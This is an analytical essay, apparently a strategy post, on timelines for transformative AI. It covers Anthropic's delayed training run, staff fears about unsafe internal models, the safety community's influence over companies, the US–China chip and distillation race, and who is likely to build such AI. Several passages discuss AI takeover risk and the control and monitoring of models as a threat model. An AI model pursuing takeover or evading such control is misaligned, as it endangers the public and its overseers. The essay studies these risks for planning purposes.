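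Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran Anthropic's delay of one training run through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so algorithms and experiments can improve during the delay.

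The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how it would affect when superintelligence arrives. The table also includes the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every leading company.

| Waiting period | Lifland: fully automated AI research | Lifland: AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
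|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models are needed once AI starts to improve itself. A 14-day wait at each generation would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement adds little. They also probably overstate the delay a company could achieve alone, since a rival that does not wait can take the lead after a few months.

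McAleese guesses that each year of preparation lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rough rate, a delay of three days would lower it by less than 0.01 points, four weeks by about 0.08 and 126 days by about 0.35. A week just before takeoff could lower the risk many times more than an ordinary week, because people would be studying the systems they need to control. Even so, these delays would help much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. Lifland and colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

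Besides delaying the model, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Safety organisations employed about 600 technical researchers in 2025, so 100 experienced engineers working with the most advanced models is a large addition. This is probably the strongest evidence from 2026 for the third premise, and it concerns how a company divides its effort more than how fast it goes.

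#### What staff say when they are not signing letters

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want their companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

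People who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so the report does not show what most staff think. But these people have as much access as anyone and still do not expect to prevail, which shows that access does not guarantee influence. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

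Some of the staff favour keeping future models inside the company. This would protect the public from misuse but do little to prevent AI takeover on short timelines, because the company would still use the models to automate its research. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outside researchers would also have less to study, so the safety community would depend even more on its members inside the company.

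### Whether the access is fading

The fourth premise can be checked against the years since 2022. At that time, the hope of influence rested on OpenAI and DeepMind having alignment teams and leaders who had expressed a commitment to safety. By late 2026, the heads of four leading companies had backed slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the promise has only partly held up in practice because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. This is still more access than outsiders could expect in 2022.

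If the safety community's influence had faded by 25% a year, as Cook assumed, and nobody had added to it, only about a third of its 2022 influence would remain today. But many people did add to it. The community also gained influence when a company whose founders shared its worries became a leading AI company, which few people would have counted on in 2022.

Persuasion may deserve only part of the credit for the safety community's influence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who says the mood among acquaintances at the companies changed in June and attributes this to increasingly persistent models and to what staff saw in internal tests. If leaders listen more when their own systems look dangerous, then influence depends both on how many years pass and on how close transformative AI is. Over the years, new builders replace the ones the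 community knows, but whoever is building transformative AI becomes easier to alarm as it gets closer. The second effect would also operate in 2034 if transformative AI were due in 2035, but by then the community would lack contacts at the companies building it unless it had made new ones.

#### Shareholders, rivals and courts

Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest amount in any public offering. Outside shareholders usually press a company to grow, but Anthropic's have almost no power to do so. Its October prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share controlled jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote. This protects safety-minded decisions from investors for as long as the founders stay safety-minded. The founders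 lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 days, and the trust's powers can also change. Influence over Anthropic therefore depends on very few people, which makes it strong now but fragile over ten or twenty years.

Investors have not yet punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delayed training run made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The shares had first fallen below the offering price a week earlier, on the day of Mills's report. But many employees now own valuable shares and lose money if the company falls behind. Going public can therefore make employees less willing to object, even when shareholders cannot outvote anyone.

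Competition has become a stronger constraint since 2022. When the leaders are only a few months apart, a company that pauses for half a year loses its lead and is no longer the one that builds transformative AI, so the safety community loses whatever influence it had through that company. Insiders who want to slow down therefore mostly ask for rules that bind every company.

Even talking about such rules has become risky. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly backing a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety discussions. Whatever the suit's merits, it gives company lawyers a reason to object to coordination, which insiders say is the one step that would let them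 slow down.

Governments are also acting sooner than simeon_c expected in 2022, when simeon_c saw a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, and then restricted access to OpenAI's. simeon_c had stricter measures in mind, such as making companies isolate their best models during training. But officials already have some of the influence over today's companies, and the safety community knows them less well than it knows the companies.

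### Whether the hope of influence speeds up the race

Many critics of the companies reject the four-premise argument and think acting on it does harm. They see a pattern that goes back to the early language models. In this pattern, people who conclude that transformative AI is coming soon, and that careful people should be at the front when it does, start a company or join one. The company has to keep up with its rivals to matter, so it makes its models more capable, which pushes the rivals to go faster. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT.

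Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. This works better for a company at the front, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field, and admits in a footnote that a company can set a good example from second place too. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice, which is a bad trade-off if the best practice on offer is still inadequate.

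Some critics go further and argue that employees cannot change a company's course at all, however good their intentions. In their view, an AGI company exists to build AGI, and its structure does not let anyone in it choose to do so much more slowly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some insiders with similar views. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that organisations converge on speeding up the technology's arrival, whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

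The strong version of this claim goes too far. Anthropic held back Mythos at a real cost, and it moved more than 100 people to safety work because its leaders chose to. AI companies also compete hard for a small number of researchers, and Amodei describes one way this gives staff some power. New recruits at Anthropic often say they came because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

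#### When it would be better to stop

The main defence of working inside the companies is that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds transformative AI quickly and 60% if one of its rivals does, and concludes that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

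The conclusion also depends on how much the race slows when one company leaves it. Let p be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it keeps racing, and g the amount by which its departure would raise the rivals' chance of success, for example because they felt less pressure. The chances of a good outcome are

- if it races: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p
- if it stops: 0.6 + g

so stopping is better only if g is greater than 0.2p. If p is one third, Anthropic's departure would have to raise its rivals' chance of success by almost seven percentage points. At McAleese's rate of one point a year, that would take nearly seven extra years. If a year close to takeoff is worth five points, it would take 16 months. With rivals only a few months behind, one company's exit is unlikely to slow the field by that much, so on these numbers the commenter is right.

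These numbers depend, however, on the assumption that Anthropic is 20 points safer than the alternatives. If it is only two points safer, an exit is worthwhile once it adds 0.7 points, which takes about eight months at McAleese's rate and less than two months at the faster one. Disagreements about working inside AI companies are often about the size of this gap, for which there is little evidence. The companies' leaders are badly placed to judge it. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic builds transformative AI first, which would make the gap 39 points in Amodei's view and stopping almost unthinkable. An OpenAI executive who trusted OpenAI as much would reach the same conclusion about OpenAI, and at least one of them would be wrong.

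The calculation concerns a whole company, and a single safety researcher who joins one adds far less to its speed. That researcher weighs a slight acceleration against the chance to get a technique adopted where it matters. The critics' argument applies more to money and talent that go toward making models more capable.

The dispute also matters for comparing timelines, because leverage doesn't account for how likely a timeline is. Work that helps if AI arrives in 2027 can also make arrival in 2027 more likely. McAleese puts the risk at 45% if AI arrives in 2027 and 37% if it arrives in 2035. On those estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from 2035 to 2027 raises the overall risk by 0.08 points, about as much as a four-week delay would remove. A planner who invests in a leading company to gain influence over it should subtract this added risk from whatever the influence achieves.

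Insiders may influence what governments do to the companies more than what the companies choose to do. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until next year. Only insiders could have described those models, and they did not have to persuade their executives first. This route gives the critics the outside pressure they want, but it still requires worried people to work at the companies. It also requires the builder to be somewhere that lets employees talk to journalists.

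## How the likely builder changes as the years pass

Today's frontier AI companies are all American, but a later builder may not be. In a research note by Taylor and MacAskill of Forethought, MacAskill gives the United States a 95% chance of beating China to AGI if timelines are short, 80% if they are medium and 50% if they are long. The value of spending years building relationships with American companies therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives.

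### Four kinds of builder

Although people usually describe the AI race as one between two countries, planning also depends on who inside each country decides what to train, how fast to go and when to stop.

| Builder | Who decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US company | Executives and directors, within the law | American companies make the most capable models |
| US government project | Officials, probably using the staff and computers of today's companies | Think tanks have proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but there is no public sign of one |
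| Chinese company under state authority | Executives, within limits that officials can tighten | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) make the leading Chinese models |
| Chinese state project | Officials | No public sign of one |

A builder in China could be a company rather than the state, though debates often treat the two as one. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September essay on pacing, which warns that "CCP-associated projects" will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. That phrase could cover both a start-up like Moonshot, which plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and a secret programme run by the Chinese Communist Party.

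Chinese officials clearly have authority over the country's AI companies. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top AI chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The companies still needed chips, so during the year they instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind that is mostly used for gaming and design and falls just under US export limits.

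There is much less evidence that officials direct the companies' research. Moonshot prefers to rent its computing power abroad, which would be odd if it were working for a state intent on self-reliance. China also has more than 1,100 large language models competing in a price war, whereas a government determined to reach superintelligence would probably pool its scarce chips. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They pointed instead to an April 2025 law that promised private firms stronger protection, and to a national programme for spreading AI through the economy. A secret project could still exist, but it would compete with the companies for the same scarce chips.

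American officials also have authority over companies, and in June 2026 they used it to withdraw Anthropic's best models for a time. The difference between a company and a company under state authority is therefore a matter of degree in both countries, and either government could go from restricting developers to running them. Taylor and MacAskill give one probability for the United States and one for China, regardless of whether companies or the government are in charge.

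### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months in late 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest model in that field whose weights anyone can download.

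Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap in test scores between US and Chinese AI as almost closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the Stanford figure as 2.7%. In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford's April figure of 2.7% and Lea's figure of 15% for some point in the same year suggest that these percentages depend heavily on the test.

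Lea's figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Scores this close are weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a more demanding test. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

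In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind American models and probably six, which fits the existing trend for Chinese models. Headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had suggested there was no gap. Mowshowitz added that the months are "denser now". If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic in October, a constant six-month lag means a growing difference in ability.

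The comparison also covers only models that companies have released or let others test. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months in 2026, so the gap between the best internal systems at each country's companies may be larger than the measured gap. A takeover or a decisive strategic advantage would depend on those internal systems.

### Why chips explain most of the gap

Computing power is China's main weakness. The United States has roughly 16 times as much for AI, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that this alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, closes roughly half of the gap. That helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips.

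These figures fit a simple rule that each fourfold difference in computing power is worth six and a half months. A sixteenfold difference is therefore worth 13 months, and an advantage equivalent to four times the chips halves that. The rule is crude, but it helps show how much changes in chip supply would matter.

China produces far less computing power than it uses. The United States makes about 50 times as much as China does, mostly because of differences in equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China can make decent chips on older machines, but AI chips also need very fast memory, which American rules have kept from China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory in only about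 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

American chips supply most of the computing power of China's AI industry, and 80,000 Hours expects their share to be about two-thirds at the end of 2027. Smugglers bring in some of these chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Most of the access comes from renting. In 2025, four Chinese engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

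China makes a third of its computing power itself. If it had only that third, the American advantage would be about 48-fold instead of 16-fold. By the rule above, Chinese models would trail by about 18 months, not counting any help from distillation.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Anthropic reported in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. OpenAI made similar accusations about people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains part of Kimi K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, since the model is also much larger than its predecessors.

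There is now some evidence that making copying harder can slow Chinese developers. The American companies began sharing information about distillation through their industry body in April, according to an account by Fudan University. By late November, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source quoted by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is only one source, but the delay is hard to explain if distillation had contributed nothing.

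### What a decade does to a chip shortage

Delay favours China mainly because it gives the country's chip industry time to mature. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes the Chinese plan in 2025 as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI to use faster. If the plan works on schedule, China's chip shortage will end around the date of the medium case.

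For China's chip output to rise from a fiftieth of America's at the end of 2026 to parity at the end of 2035, the ratio of Chinese to American output has to grow 54% a year. If American output doubled every year, Chinese output would have to triple every year. Parity by the end of 2045 would require the ratio to grow about 23% a year. Parity by the end of 2027 would require a fiftyfold gain in one year, so China's domestic chip industry is irrelevant to the short-timeline case.

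China can also gain ground if America loses some of its advantage, much of which depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the best chips. Ord notes that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, cutting off the West's biggest supply of chips. Such a war would also hurt Chinese industry, but it would affect China's AI companies less if they had already switched to chips made at home.

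### Export controls on short and long timelines

If Ord is right, the American controls on chip sales, which began in 2022, hold China back now but help it later. They deny China computing power, but they also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which will have had 13 years of practice by 2035. Ord says White House officials considered this while drafting the controls but were focused on shorter timelines. Two months after the controls began, Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, similarly wrote that they might make it much harder for China to catch up, but that China would probably try harder than ever to make its own chips.

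Alexander rejects the argument that selling chips would keep China dependent, arguing that China wants self-sufficiency whatever America does and would use American chips while developing its own. Beijing's decision to turn down the H200, a good chip, to protect domestic ones supports this. But by 2026 China had lived with controls for more than three years, and nobody knows whether it would have refused the same offer in 2021.

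The short-term benefit is much easier to estimate. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about 1.7 times as much if it sold its best-value chips freely. If the countries' total stocks eventually reached that last ratio, the rule of six and a half months per fourfold difference would put China only about two and a half months behind, before accounting for distillation.

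Export controls almost certainly help keep the builder American if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2045, they could make an American builder more or less likely. Controls may still be worth having on longer timelines because they give the safety community more years to work, but any lead they produce may not last as long as the controls do.

### Electricity, factories and slow takeoff

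Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks China's large electricity supply matters little in AI for now, though many commentators consider it an advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot substitute for advanced chips and memory. The large supply does help China run less efficient chips.

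Qian's argument is about whether America can safely slow down in the next few years, and it weakens with time. If Chinese factories can make enough chips by 2040, electricity may become the scarce input, and a country that can build power stations quickly would have an advantage it could not use in 2026. Manufacturing capacity would also be more useful later. China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to The Next Web, but they don't help a company that needs better chips next month.

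Factories would matter more in a late takeoff, which would probably depend more on chip production than an early, software-driven one would. Taylor and MacAskill think China may be better than America at expanding industrial production quickly, so a late takeoff could begin with America ahead and end with China ahead.

Suppose America has four times as many AI chips as China when a software-driven takeoff begins, and its stock doubles every nine months while China's doubles every six. China would catch up after three years, but if the takeoff lasts only a few months, America's lead would hardly change. A lead that would disappear on long timelines can therefore be decisive on short ones.

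This mechanism depends on a country's chip industry having matured first, because a country that cannot make good chips gains little from building more factories. American companies could also build plants in allied countries. The mechanism strengthens the case for a Chinese lead in 2045 much more than for one in 2035.

### What a slump would change

Long timelines also leave room for an investment slump. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that AI may take until 2035 because today's methods hit their limits and a short "AI winter" follows. Ord thinks a burst bubble could eliminate the companies that overextended themselves to be first. The new leaders might be American companies that are small today, companies that do not yet exist, or a government that bought what remained of the failed companies.

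A slump would less obviously favour China. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures. If American investment fell by 90% and Chinese investment held steady, America would still invest 2.3 times as much. The six leading Chinese companies also together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and Lea thinks the Chinese industry could stay unprofitable until 2030.

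State money, which the figures for private funding leave out, could carry Chinese companies through a slump that ruined American ones. But we can be more confident that a slump would make the leading companies hard to predict than that it would change which country leads. After a slump, knowing which companies led in 2026 would be poor evidence about which will lead in 2035, even if the builder were still American.

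### Why delay brings in the US government

Governments take years to notice a technology, pass laws about it and hire people who understand it. For this reason, simeon_c thought some governments, and especially their defence organisations, would try to build AGI themselves if it came after 2030. Taylor and MacAskill also think government control becomes more likely as timelines lengthen.

Washington began to intervene well before then. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already providing these services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The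 waiting period that Amodei wants written into law would add another rule.

All of these are things a regulator does or proposes. To become the builder, the government would have to decide what gets trained. It could get there in steps, first inspecting models, then controlling who may use them, then paying for the computers and restricting the staff to people with security clearance. At each step officials would take over decisions from executives, and there would be no single day on which the company became a government project.

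simeon_c argued that an organisation new to AI would need more than a couple of years to catch up, because the existing companies have built large internal libraries of code and tricks. This applies to a government department as much as to a start-up. Before about 2030, an American government project would almost have to use the teams and equipment of today's companies. By 2045, officials would have had time to train their own teams.

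Rivalry with China could hasten a shift from private companies to a US government project. A president who believed that China was months from superintelligence would have a strong reason to take control of the leading companies, and military and intelligence agencies are already interested in models that can find and exploit software flaws. A government project is therefore most likely when there is also a serious possibility that China will build transformative AI, so a planner who expects either should give more weight to the other.

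### The forecasts

In the Forethought note, MacAskill gives odds on which country wins the race to AGI and a probability that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage. The note also includes Taylor's direct estimates of each country's chance of gaining such an advantage. Multiplying MacAskill's probability by his odds for each country gives figures comparable to Taylor's, provided that the winner's nationality does not affect the chance of gaining the advantage.

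| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: the US wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| MacAskill: some country gains a decisive advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Implied by MacAskill: the US gains one | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| Implied by MacAskill: China gains one | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Taylor: the US gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Taylor: China gains one | 10% | 30% | 50% |

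Taylor and MacAskill nearly agree on the United States' chance of becoming dominant. Taylor gives China about twice the chance that MacAskill does in the short and medium cases, and in the long case thinks China is more likely than the United States to end up dominant. The difference comes partly from their estimates of the chance that nobody dominates, which Taylor puts at 15% in 2045 and MacAskill at 40%.

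These are two people's guesses, and neither explains how the figures follow from chip output or any other measurement. The claim that China is more likely to lead if timelines are long is better supported than the size of the change. The direction still matters a lot for work that is useful only if China leads, such as work on the Chinese safety community. On MacAskill's figures, a Chinese lead is ten times as likely with long timelines as with short ones, and on Taylor's, a Chinese decisive advantage is five times as likely.

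simeon_c's forecasts from December 2022 are old enough to compare with events.

| Forecast in December 2022 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power is still centralised, if AGI comes before 2030 | 60% | Holding: one company makes the best lithography machines |
| China catches up with Western companies by 2035 | 35% | Open: about six months behind |
| China is likelier to lead after 2030 than before | 85% | Open, though the reasons given still apply |
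| Some governments are in the race, if AGI comes after 2030 | 80% | None known to be building; the US government restricts models and chips |
| There are more suppliers of computing power after 2030 | 90% | On course: Huawei is developing systems for training with Z.ai and DeepSeek |

Four of the thirteen years covered by the 35% forecast have passed without a catch-up, though the forecast still looks plausible. If the chance of catching up had been the same every year, the remaining chance would now be about 26%. But simeon_c expected catching up to depend largely on a domestic chip industry, which was never likely to be ready by 2026, so the forecast should fall by less.

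The British AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, it would close in about 2030. But that projection rests on two overlapping ranges, and in Epoch AI's longer record the gap has moved between four and fourteen months with no sustained trend towards zero.

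simeon_c's 35% and MacAskill's 20% for a Chinese win in 2035 may look inconsistent, but they answer different questions. Drawing level is easier than winning. If China has a 35% chance of drawing level by 2035 and would then win about half the time, its chance of winning is about 18%.

### Whether China is in the race at all

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, and its top leaders had not made it a national goal. They wanted AI in factories, schools and offices, to help the economy depend less on cheap exports. Alexander, on the opposite side of the debate, makes the same observation, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be relaxed about a rival having AI one or two years more advanced.

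This is a good reason to put a low probability on a Chinese win if timelines are short, and it fits MacAskill's 5%. It is a much weaker reason if timelines are long. Leaders who doubted in 2025 have until 2045 to change their minds, and a convincing demonstration by an American company might change them in weeks. Wide adoption is also no handicap if a late takeoff depends on factories, because such a takeoff would need the robots and power stations that China is building for ordinary economic reasons.

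The evidence is from 2025 and concerns the state. Individual companies may have more ambitious aims than their government, and Alexander names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception to the general scepticism. If such a company succeeded, the state could then take an interest in what it had built.

### Whether a follower can overtake

China's recent success has depended partly on being second. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers can get close to Claude, but it needs some other method to surpass it. Published research and staff hired from rivals can likewise help a company catch up, but are not enough to put it ahead. Someone has to make each advance before Chinese companies can copy it, and so far the most capable models have all come from America. On this view, a steady lag of half a year is what we would expect from a follower and gives no sign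 that China will ever lead.

The largest disadvantage of being second is the shortage of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on such computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Researchers with fewer chips can test fewer of their own ideas. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries and that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

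But migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, according to the Stanford figures. Both findings can be true, since researchers who already live in America may stay while fewer arrive. Whether current researchers stay matters most for 2027, but new arrivals matter more for 2045, because by then a large part of the field will be people who have not yet chosen where to study.

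A new method could also cancel much of a leader's advantage, as the transformer did to companies with older language systems. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and the medium case is nine years away. Companies that are behind will likely stay behind if progress continues along today's path, but a surprising turn, which is more likely on a long timeline, would make the order of the leaders harder to predict.

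### Whether a Chinese lead could come early

China could also get ahead sooner than its chips allow by stealing the weights of the best American model. The stolen model would be as capable as the original, whereas a distilled copy is somewhat worse. Anthropic gave protecting its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run, so its executives take the danger seriously.

A theft would bring China level with American companies on the day it happened, but staying level would be harder. In a software-driven takeoff, progress depends on how many copies of the AI researcher a country can run and how many experiments they can do. With a sixteenth of the computing power, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies. To take the lead, it would probably also need something else, such as a long pause by American companies after the theft, or a second theft. This route to a Chinese lead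 is the main reason to keep the probability of a Chinese builder in 2027 well above zero. It is also a reason that security work at American companies affects who builds transformative AI as well as how safe the model is.

### How far American policy can move the odds

The Commerce Department's November rule is the most serious attempt so far to stop China from using American chips abroad. If Moonshot loses all overseas computing power, it expects at least 12 months between major releases instead of six. A person familiar with the company thinks Kimi K4 may slip to around mid-2027. GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months.

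Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation affects Chinese companies sooner than the loss of rented computers does, because they use other models' answers in the later stages of training, which produce frequent updates. Losing rented computers affects the pretraining of each new flagship model. If both pressures continue, Chinese companies will probably fall further behind during 2027, which makes an American builder even more likely if timelines are short.

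American policy can also shrink the lead. Washington allowed H200 sales in the same year that it restricted chip rentals, and two presidential elections will take place before the end of 2035. A deliberate slowdown could also shrink the lead. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, both countries face the same difficulty, and the gap changes mainly through chips. If it arrives late because American companies alone have agreed to wait, a six-month pause erases a six-month lead. Amodei recognises this limit and wants a larger lead to leave more room to slow down. Qian replies that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

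The best early evidence about the medium case may come from Chinese factories during the next year. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If Huawei's chips can do this while the American restrictions hold, MacAskill's 80% for 2035 will look too high. If Moonshot and Z.ai are still waiting for Nvidia hardware at the end of the year, the ten-year plan is probably behind schedule, and we should expect a Chinese builder to become likely later too.

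## How much influence there would be over a Chinese developer or a government project

If DeepSeek or a government department builds transformative AI, the safety community's contacts at Anthropic and OpenAI will be of little help. How much this matters depends on how likely each builder is and how much influence the community would have over it. A planner can combine the two into an average:

average influence = sum over builders of (chance that the builder is first × influence over that builder)

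The table sets influence over one of today's American companies at 1 as a unit of measurement, which doesn't mean that the companies do whatever safety researchers ask. The figures of 0.4 for a US government project and 0.2 for a Chinese developer are illustrative guesses. The odds for the two countries match MacAskill's, but the split of the US odds between companies and the government is also a guess.

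| | US company | US government project | Chinese developer | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over the builder | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Odds for 2027 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.93 |
| Odds for 2035 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Odds for 2045 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.42 |

The 2045 figure, for example, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2. On these numbers, a technique that needs the builder's cooperation would do about 1.4 times as much good in 2027 as in 2035, and 2.2 times as much as in 2045, if everything else were equal. Taylor and MacAskill think success is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines, which roughly cancels out the advantage over 2035. An influence of 1 over the leading American company is probably too high for 2045, since the leader by then may be a company that doesn't exist yet. If it were 0.6, the 2045 average would fall to 0.34.

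### Inside a US government project

In their Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill expect the safety community to find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project than it now does to reach company leaders, even after years of building political connections. They don't spell out why, but the likely reasons are secrecy, procurement and political control.

A government that saw transformative AI as a strategic asset would probably classify the model's weights, the training methods and the results of safety tests. Staff would need security clearances, which would shut out most foreigners and delay everyone else. The project could not simply let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR's researchers. Employees who took their worries to a reporter, as some did to Mills, could go to prison. Outside researchers would struggle to make a system safe without knowing how it worked.

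In a government project, the safety community would have to persuade the officials who write procurement requirements and the technical bodies that advise them. A company can adopt a monitoring method because one team leader likes it, but a government department mostly gets what its contracts specify, and a method left out of one contract may have to wait for the next. Working through officials is slower, but a written requirement binds every contractor and may outlast the official who wrote it.

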